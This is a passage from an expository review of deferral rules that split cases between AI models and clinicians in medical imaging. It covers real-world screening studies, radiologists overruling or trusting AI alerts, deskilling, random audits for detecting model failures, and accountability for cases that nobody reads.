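Even ideal tuning data describe how clinicians read before the deferral rule existed. The simulations of decision referral and CoDoC assume that clinicians will make the same decisions about the cases they receive once the rule is in use. But radiologists in a real clinic know that a model has sorted their list, may see its output, and can often choose whether to follow it. Several recent studies found that radiologists in this position often behave differently than the simulations assume.

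### Decision referral in German clinics

The largest practical test of decision referral is PRAIM, an observational study in the German screening programme. It used a commercial product from Vara, the company behind Leibig and colleagues' simulation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women.

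The software tagged 57% of the examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, its safety net displayed a warning if a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, and the radiologist could then change or keep the verdict. Radiologists could still read the examinations tagged normal.

Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning from the software. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 (52%) of the 2,233 warnings they saw. The 1,077 warnings they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in the group that used the software.

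Radiologists followed the normal tags more often, but not always. Of 154,891 examinations tagged normal in that group, they sent 8,032 to a consensus conference anyway. The conferences led to the recall of 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer, or one for every 95 recalls.

These counts show roughly what the model and the radiologists each added. The model's warnings led to the detection of 204 cancers that a radiologist had first judged normal, although the other reader might have flagged some of them without the software's help. Radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations the model had tagged normal, or one for every 7,700 such examinations. They spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these examinations, and two radiologists read each one, so they read for about 170 hours per cancer found, not counting time spent on the conferences and the 1,885 false alarms. A programme could reasonably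 decide that those hours would be better used elsewhere.

Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were correct. Some of the women flagged by those warnings may have had cancers that will appear between screenings or at the next one, and the researchers plan to check after two to three years.

### How much of the German gain is real?

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group that used the software and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

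The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, which helps with suspicious images, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when both readers had marked the images in the same software.

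As a result, the AI group contained a larger share of women who looked healthy. The model had tagged 59.4% of the AI group's examinations as normal, compared with 53.3% of the control group's. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to replace their planned analysis with one that weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on the model's prediction and on which radiologists read them.

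The weighting changes the results considerably. Without it, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 6.0, a difference of about 8%, compared with 17.6% after weighting. The unweighted recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Healthier women were more often selected into the AI group, which should have hidden part of the gain in detection, so a larger figure after weighting makes sense. A test with an imaginary intervention, which should have had no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%. But its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the weighting may have left a moderate bias.

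More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The software group had 1.4 of these per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group. Invasive cancers were only slightly more common with the software, at 5.2 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, and that difference could be chance. Leibig and colleagues' simulation had shown the same pattern. The most aggressive grade of invasive cancer was slightly less common in the software group. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which is too short to show whether the extra detection prevents interval cancers.

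The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read. This calculation again assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study.

### What happened when nobody read the low-risk examinations

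A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried this in a prospective study of 31,301 women, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Allegretto describes the study in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Examinations that Transpara, a commercial model, classified as low risk counted as normal without any radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read each of the others with the model's support. The team compared this approach with ordinary double reading of every examination.

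In the Spanish study, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, an increase of about 15%. The German calculation had suggested that recalls would fall by about 15% if nobody read the low-risk examinations.

Per 1,000 women, the new arrangement found one more cancer and recalled seven more women, six of whom were healthy. Ordinary double reading had recalled 48 women and found 6.3 cancers, so the proportion of recalled women who had cancer hardly changed. That proportion usually falls when radiologists only become more willing to recall women, so its stability suggests that they also got somewhat better at spotting cancers. However, a programme short of appointments for further tests may not be able to handle the additional recalls.

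All of the increase must have come from the examinations that radiologists read, because an unread examination can't lead to a recall. Neither detection nor recall could have risen if they had read this third as they would have under double reading, so they must have changed how they read. The model's support is one likely reason. Another is that cancer was more common among the examinations left to them. With nearly two-thirds removed, about 2% of the remaining examinations would have involved a detected cancer, compared with 0.6% before. Such a change can make radiologists more willing to recall women, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had warned. The study changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

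Local rules may also explain part of the contrast with Germany. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* describes the screening programme in Córdoba, where Elías-Cabot works. The programme has no arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader wants to. In Germany, consensus conferences recalled only half of the women for whom radiologists had accepted a warning. If the Spanish study followed Córdoba's usual practice, it had no conference to filter out false alarms.

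The results also depended on the type of image. On ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, both stayed stable while the workload fell by 65.5%, which is close to what a simulation of normal triage would predict.

A detection rate doesn't count the cancers that screening missed. Any cancer in the unread examinations will be found only through symptoms or at the next screen, so the case for leaving them unread still depends on follow-up. Allegretto reports that the researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

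### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

When Kelly and colleagues simulated Google's model as the second reader, they had to guess what arbitrators would decide. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had real arbitrators make those decisions in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

The study used past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up. One arm kept the original decisions of the first and second readers, while the other replaced the second reader with the model. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs on the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration, following each centre's normal procedure. They could see the areas the model had marked. Their decisions did not affect any woman's care.

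| When the cancer came to light | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | Reader and model, before arbitration | Reader and model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen (352 women) | 100.0 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Between screens (136 women) | 15.4 | 5.9 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| At the next screen (235 women) | 12.8 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 |

*Percentage of women with cancer whom each arm would recall, from Warren and colleagues.*

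Before arbitration, the first reader and the model together had flagged about 124 of the 371 women whose cancers came to light later, compared with about 51 for two human readers. After arbitration, about 31 of these women would have been recalled for tests with the model and about 21 without it. Using the model therefore brought about 73 more of them to the arbitrators' attention, but only about ten more would have been recalled. Overall detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the model and 7.6 without it, which is no clear gain.

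The arbitrators overruled 93 of the model's correct recalls, including 13 for cancers that the original screening had found. Experts had recorded the cancer's position in 84 of these women. In 36 of the 84, the model had marked only the wrong place, so further tests might have found nothing. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. In the other 24, it had marked a cancer but had also marked healthy tissue or missed one of several cancers.

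Arbitrators also spared many healthy women further tests by dismissing 2,307 of the model's 3,124 false alarms. If they had accepted every recall they overruled, they would have found up to 93 more cancers and sent about 25 more healthy women for tests for each one. That ratio rises to nearly 50 if only cancers that the model had marked in the right place count. With these numbers of healthy women and cancers, weighting sensitivity and specificity equally would justify up to 62 false alarms for one more cancer. The arbitrators were too strict by that standard, but a programme that gives more weight to false alarms would agree with their decisions.

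The readers had some reason to doubt the model. It does not use earlier mammograms, and an area that has looked the same for three years is less worrying than a new one. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the model's arm. Of the 21 readers who answered a question about trust in the model, 15 chose "somewhat", the second-lowest point on a five-point scale.

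The arrangement still saved work. Replacing one reader with the model cut screen readings by about 46%, after accounting for examinations the model can't process. Arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other, but if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time fell by about 40%.

The extra cancers the model detects are useful only if clinicians don't overrule its recalls. Under strict decision referral, nobody can overrule the model's most confident recalls. Warren and colleagues mention sending such cases straight to further tests as one possible change. That would keep more of the cancers that only the model finds, but also more of its false alarms.

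### Why radiologists gain so little from advice

Arbitrators can have good reasons to overrule a model, but radiologists also make systematic errors when they combine its output with their own judgment. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in an experiment with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The paper first appeared in 2023 and was last revised in August 2026.

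Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with a model's probabilities, and some with both. For each finding, they gave the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. A finding counted as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%, so accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

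The model had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' own reached an AUC of 0.88, which shows that the radiologists' probabilities contained useful information that the model's did not. When the radiologists combined the two themselves, their answers moved closer to the model's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history did reduce the average distance between their answers and the reference standard, by 4%.

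The lack of an average effect hides gains and losses that cancel out. The model's advice helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Somebody who used the advice correctly might gain nothing from an unsure model, but should not get worse. To explain the harm, the researchers fitted a formula for how radiologists update their beliefs:

log odds after advice = *b* × (evidence from the model) + *d* × (log odds before advice)

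The odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A radiologist who combined the information perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the evidence that the model adds to what she has already seen. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the model's evidence much too little weight. In that version, they also treated the model's opinion as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

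Clinicians who give a model's advice too little weight still move their estimates in the right direction, so the advice is less useful but not harmful. Clinicians who treat the model's opinion as independent of their own can move their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have some finding, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The model's estimate is 30%. That is twice the usual rate, so on its own it looks like support for the finding. But the model's estimate already takes the same shadow into account, and it is lower than hers. Among patients with such a shadow, a score of 30% may be evidence against the finding, and the correct estimate might be 32%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would instead raise her estimate to 47%.

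They calculated that assuming independence pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the radiologists' answers were further from the reference standard with the advice than without it.

### Who should decide each X-ray?

Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the model, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the model's advice should decide each case. Their method resembles the deferral rules in earlier sections. For each probability the model gave, they compared the expected cost of errors under the three arrangements, adding $10 whenever a radiologist read the case.

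For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung), the model should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%. They should read most of these without the model's output, because they do better without it when the model is unsure. When the model is confident, it does better alone than a radiologist who partly ignores its output, so those cases should go to the model.

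This is the best experimental argument for deferral over assistance, but the recommended policy was only simulated, and none of the radiologists worked under it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive only selected cases may expect them to be harder and read them differently. The policy also applies to one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist who opens an X-ray looks for all of them. The model dates from 2019 and uses only the X-ray, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer cases to radiologists.

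The data set in which Sun and colleagues found a large benefit from assisted reading comes from the same experiment. The results of the two analyses therefore conflict on nearly the same readings, although Sun and colleagues pooled the radiologists' answers and chose by the type of finding.

Outside radiology, the evidence also suggests that people often add little to a model that outperforms them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (standardised difference −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

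That is discouraging for a hospital that plans to show its clinicians the output of a model that outperforms them. It is much weaker evidence about deferral, because in nearly all of these experiments a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's opinion, even in the cases on which the AI was more accurate.

### Habits change after the first year

An experiment shows how radiologists treat an unfamiliar model, and their behaviour may change as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 CT scans from an American hospital system that began using AI software in 2019. The software looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologists' queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

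In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed roughly stable. When the software found no clot, radiologists disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The early rejections fit the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues found. The later fall could mean that radiologists learned from patients' outcomes how reliable the software was. It could also reflect automation bias or fear of being blamed for dismissing a correct alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they have the radiologists' and the software's conclusions but no independent reference standard.

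Whether the change was good depends on how often the alerts were wrong. If 10 in every 100 alerts were wrong, radiologists who rejected 30 dismissed at least 20 real clots, so rejecting 12 was an improvement. If 25 were wrong, radiologists who rejected only 12 accepted at least 13 false alarms. The hospital system's overall diagnosis rate was 10.1% of scans before the software and 10.3% after, and patients' death rates were also roughly unchanged.

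Follow-up scans don't establish whether the radiologists or the software was right either. For some patients, radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, both found no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Fewer than 4% of patients had a follow-up scan in that time, and they were probably not typical.

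Radiologists also varied widely around these averages. After five years, the typical radiologist rejected almost none of the alerts, while some rejected about half. Among those who disagreed most, the rejection rate fell from about 65% to 30% over the first two years and then rose to about 50%.

A deferral rule's estimates of clinician accuracy can therefore go out of date even if the model, the scanner and the patients stay the same. A rule fitted to first-year readings would be based on radiologists who often overruled the software. Two years later, the same radiologists would mostly repeat the software's positive results, so deferring those cases to them would change fewer decisions. Hiding the model's output on deferred cases should prevent this drift, but not a gradual loss of skill, if that occurs.

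### Separate roles or assisted reading?

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol draw on such findings in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) to argue that radiologists and AI should have separate roles instead of both working on the same judgement. The AI might prepare information before the radiologist reads the image, or draft the report afterwards. Or the two could divide the cases, with the AI deciding some and radiologists the others, which amounts to deferral. Separate roles would avoid both errors in the experiment, because nobody would have to merge two overlapping opinions.

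Those who prefer assisted reading of every case can point to the randomized MASAI trial in Sweden. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* explains that earlier results had shown higher detection, but a key question was whether this would mean fewer interval cancers. HealthDay reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, enough to show that assisted reading was no worse on this measure. PRAIM and the Spanish study have no comparable result yet.

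In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, an expert praises the trial for using AI as decision support, "not as a substitute for the radiologist". The expert also welcomes the 44% reduction in reading work, which frees time for complex cases. The Spanish arrangement reduced reading work by 63.6%, so keeping a human reader for every woman loses some of the saving but retains much of it.

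Supporters of assistance can also argue that radiologists' errors may be correctable. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with the model's advice. If all of them had combined the information correctly, assisted reading would have been the best choice for many more cases. The participants saw 50 examples of the model's output before they began, but long practice with feedback might teach them more. How the software presents its advice may matter too. The German safety net shows its advice only after the radiologist has made her decision, and only if the two strongly conflict, so an uncertain score has less chance to sway her.

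These positions conflict less than they seem to. MASAI compared assisted reading with unassisted double reading, so it shows that assistance can improve on ordinary practice, but it did not test deferral. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that deferral could do better still, but only by simulation, and for single readers using one model. A breast screening programme choosing today has much better evidence for assisted reading. The argument for separate roles is a good reason to run a trial that compares the two directly.

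### No trial of a fitted rule yet

No published prospective trial appears to have tested a rule fitted to defer to clinicians only where they add accuracy. So far, all results for CoDoC and the trained rejectors come from past readings.

None of the three studies chose cases by estimating where radiologists would be more accurate than the model. PRAIM comes closest, because its product grew out of a simulation that chose thresholds by the combined accuracy of the model and radiologists. But for PRAIM itself, the company set the thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. Radiologists could ignore both. In the Spanish study, the model's decision stood for the examinations it kept, but the model chose them because they looked low risk. In MASAI, the risk score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram.

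One obstacle to such a trial may be its size. In the English data, CoDoC with double reading raised sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, a randomized trial would need about 2,900 women with cancer in each group. At the cancer rate in those data, each group would need about 180,000 women, making the whole trial more than three times as large as MASAI. Testing whether the fitted rule is better than a simple pair of confidence thresholds would take even more women, because CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the English mammograms.

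## Do clinicians still oversee a model that defers to them only where they add accuracy?

A deferral rule that maximises accuracy sends clinicians fewer cases as the model improves. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician was right and the model wrong on 30. If a new version of the model got 25 of those right without making new errors, deferral could correct at most five. A perfect model would have no cases to defer. CoDoC came close to this with the two tuberculosis models that no score-based rule could improve much.

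Hospitals also have reasons other than past accuracy to involve clinicians. Clinicians may notice new kinds of failure, and somebody has to answer for wrong decisions. Both tasks need people who still read cases well enough to judge the model's work. The inequality *h* − *m* > *c* leaves out these reasons, so a rule can be optimal on past cases and still leave a hospital with nobody who would notice the model getting worse.

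### Failures that go unnoticed

Suppose a model clears every mammogram that scores below 0.1, because past readings showed that radiologists added no accuracy at those scores. The hospital then buys new X-ray machines, and some mammograms with clearly visible tumours score only 0.05. A radiologist would find many of these tumours, so she should now read these mammograms. But the rule still uses the old estimates of how much accuracy radiologists add, and because no radiologist reads the low-scoring mammograms, the hospital gets no new readings to correct those estimates.

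The hospital keeps collecting radiologists' readings, but only at the model scores where it already defers. The model's false alarms are discovered quickly, because recalled women have further tests. Missed cancers may take years to appear, and even then the hospital learns only that the model was wrong. To find out whether a radiologist would have been right, someone has to reread the old mammogram, preferably mixed in with those of healthy women so that the reader doesn't know it shows a cancer.

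### What a random audit can find

To remedy this, radiologists can read a random sample of the cases that the model doesn't defer, without seeing its output. If the hospital mixes these audit cases in with the deferred ones, radiologists can't tell them apart and will probably read both with the same care.

Suppose the model wrongly clears 2 in every 1,000 cases it keeps. The chance that a randomly chosen case is not one of these is 0.998, so the chance that 1,500 audits include at least one is

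1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal. At that rate, 1,500 readings would take about 16 hours. But the audit finds a wrongly cleared case only if the auditor recognises it or later follow-up reveals it. If the auditor recognises 60% of such cases, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 83%, and a 95% chance would take about 2,500 readings.

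Errors in breast screening may be much rarer than this. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 7,700 examinations the model had tagged normal. At that rate, a programme would need to audit about 23,000 such examinations for a 95% chance of including one with a cancer. The radiologists could see the normal tag, so readers who couldn't see it might find more cancers.

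Every programme accepts some misses, so finding one missed cancer doesn't show that the model has got worse. Detecting a change in the miss rate is harder. If 2 in every 1,000 cleared cases are usually cleared wrongly, 1,500 audits of cleared cases will include three errors on average. A hospital that raised the alarm at six or more would do so needlessly about 8% of the time. It would also miss a doubling of the true rate about 45% of the time, even with a perfect auditor.

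Audits can also be slow. Suppose the model keeps 60,000 examinations a year and radiologists audit 5% of them. Reaching 1,500 audits takes six months, and by then the model has wrongly cleared about 60 women. It would make sense for the hospital to audit much more after a software update or a change of machine, and less once the results look stable. The hospital can also test each new software version on stored images of known cancers before using it. This takes no radiologist's time, but it can't show how the software performs on a new machine, because the stored images come from the old ones.

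### When the auditor is the weaker judge

If the model is more accurate than the auditor, most of their disagreements will be the auditor's mistakes. Suppose 1,500 audited examinations include three cancers the model missed, and the auditor has a sensitivity of 60% for those cancers and a specificity of 95%. She will flag about two of the cancers and 75 healthy women. A hospital that counted every flag as a model error would conclude that the model wrongly clears 51 women in 1,000, when the true figure is two. If the hospital then deferred these cases to radiologists, accuracy would fall.

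An audit reading therefore shouldn't automatically replace the model's decision. A conference can review the disagreements, and further tests can settle the most worrying ones. For the rest, the hospital has to wait for follow-up to show whether the model or the auditor was right, and it needs that comparison to refit the rule. A rise in disagreements can still be a useful early warning, even from a weaker auditor, as long as auditors haven't changed how readily they flag women.

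An audit can also mislead when the auditor and the model agree, because both may have overlooked the same faint tumours. This problem is easier to avoid where an independent test exists. A tuberculosis centre could estimate how many cases the model had missed, without a radiologist's opinion, by giving the sputum test to a random sample of the people whose X-rays the model cleared.

Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that where rules require radiologists to check a model's work, a centre could use the analysis behind CoDoC to find where they are least likely to catch the model's errors, and spend less of their time there. This makes sense for known weaknesses, but the analysis describes past cases, and a new failure could appear at the scores where radiologists used to add nothing. A hospital could therefore audit, say, 10% of cases near the deferral region and 1% of all others. It would then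 count each error from the second group ten times as heavily as one from the first when estimating the overall error rate.

### Do clinicians lose their skill?

Audits work only if radiologists can still read images well. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. Zhou (2025) summarises and criticises their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

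These doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so such a large loss of skill within three months would be surprising. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

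In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when software reliably handles one part. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skill disappear. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues reply to these and other critics that they designed their study to generate hypotheses, and that trials should now test whether the effect is real.

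A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the software and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the experienced group allows for a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

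The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

Neither study tells us much about deferral. In both, doctors did every examination themselves while the software showed them where to look, so they could come to rely on its marks. A radiologist who receives deferred cases without the model's output can't rely on it, but she risks getting too little practice. Decision referral cut human readings by 80.7% in the Australian simulation, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read fewer than 1,000. She might still see many of the cancers, but far fewer normal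 breasts. Trainees may suffer most, since *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* warns that detection software can disrupt how they learn to search an image, and deferral would leave them far fewer images to learn from.

Loss of skill could also reinforce itself. If radiologists get worse, *h* falls, and a refitted rule sends them fewer cases, so they practise even less. Each refit would be right for current patients, because the radiologists would have become less accurate. Audit readings interrupt this process by giving radiologists practice on cases they would otherwise never see. This is a reason to do more audit readings than finding errors alone would justify.

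### Can the rule work for medical questions?

Whether a mammogram shows cancer has one right answer, but a question such as whether to stop taking a medicine before surgery can have several acceptable ones. An answer can also be mostly right but leave out a dangerous detail. One way to compare answers is to score them against criteria written by physicians, as OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench (2025) does. Then *m* and *h* would be the expected scores of the model's answer and the physician's, and the rule would defer a question if the physician's score was likely to be higher by more than *c*. But meeting the physicians' criteria doesn't guarantee that the patient will do better.

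Outcomes are hard to use instead. A radiologist's reading doesn't change whether a woman already has cancer, but medical advice changes what a patient does, so records may show what happened after a doctor's answer but not what would have happened after the model's. Few collections of past questions contain answers from both, let alone outcomes. Even for the simpler task of classifying clinical text, *L2D-Clinical* (2026) needs labelled cases to train its deferral rule. For one task, language models produced the labels and human experts checked only 5% of them. *L2D-Clinical* also hands difficult texts to a language model instead of a clinician.

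Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can decide when to hand over a case. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, showed three models 50 synthetic patients, once each with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the patient's information. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. They disagreed on 37 of the 50 patients even when they had all the information. One model, Qwen, asked for more in half of those cases, although nothing was left to reveal.

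Yang and Wu compared these three choices with a simpler version in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. With three choices, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. It could avoid an error either by finding the right diagnosis or by deferring, and no clinician judged the deferred cases. Yang and Wu acknowledge that there are no clinically validated labels for when deferral is right. The models also had no information about how well a clinician would do, so their deferral was closer to deferring when uncertain than to deferring where a clinician adds accuracy.

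Some models rarely express doubt. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave models medical questions with an option to abstain. Microsoft's phi-4 answered about 55% correctly but abstained on only 1.4%. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found a similar problem when models graded clinical answers. Physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder, but the two models that agreed best with physicians never abstained, so no one could use abstentions to decide which grades to check.

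Another approach is for the model to defer to a physician on every piece of individual advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system that interviews patients and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan, but may not share either with the patient until a physician approves it. In 60 simulated consultations, physicians reviewed the system's work in less time than physicians in earlier research had spent on whole consultations. The reviewers' edits did not improve quality by a statistically significant amount, although 60 cases may be too few to detect a modest improvement. If the edits did not improve quality, the review was useful mainly because a physician took responsibility for the advice.

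### Who answers for a case that nobody reads?

Vedadi and colleagues explain that diagnosis and treatment planning are regulated activities for which a licensed professional must remain accountable. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to effectively oversee, override and stop high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software. It doesn't require a person to check every medical result, and these requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. Whether a model may decide alone therefore depends mostly on national rules and on the use for which a regulator has cleared the product.

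A programme could make one senior radiologist responsible for the deferral rule, its thresholds and the audits. She would answer for the model's decisions without having seen each mammogram, much as the head of a laboratory answers for automated blood tests. Whether regulators and courts would accept this for cancer screening is uncertain. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* takes the stricter view that a radiologist must have the final say in everything AI supports, to manage liability and protect patients.

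People who put accuracy first can object that this protection may cause harm. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, having the clinician decide every case would raise errors from 70 to 120. A human check may also become a formality. Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that clinicians may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Such caution may partly explain why radiologists in the American hospital system rejected fewer of the blood-clot software's alerts after the first year.

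The best argument for having radiologists read everything is that a faulty model update can affect patients at every hospital that installs it, whereas a radiologist's mistakes affect her own patients. If radiologists read all 60,000 examinations a year that the model keeps, they would get through 1,500 in about nine days, compared with six months under a 5% audit. Reading everything need not lower accuracy if the model's decision stands unless a conference finds good reason to change it. The main drawback is then the time it takes radiologists.

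The time radiologists spend checking the model is easiest to justify when the model is new or has just changed, because the hospital then knows least about how it will fail. It is harder to justify after several years of good follow-up results, because radiologists could spend that time on women whose mammograms they read better than the model does.
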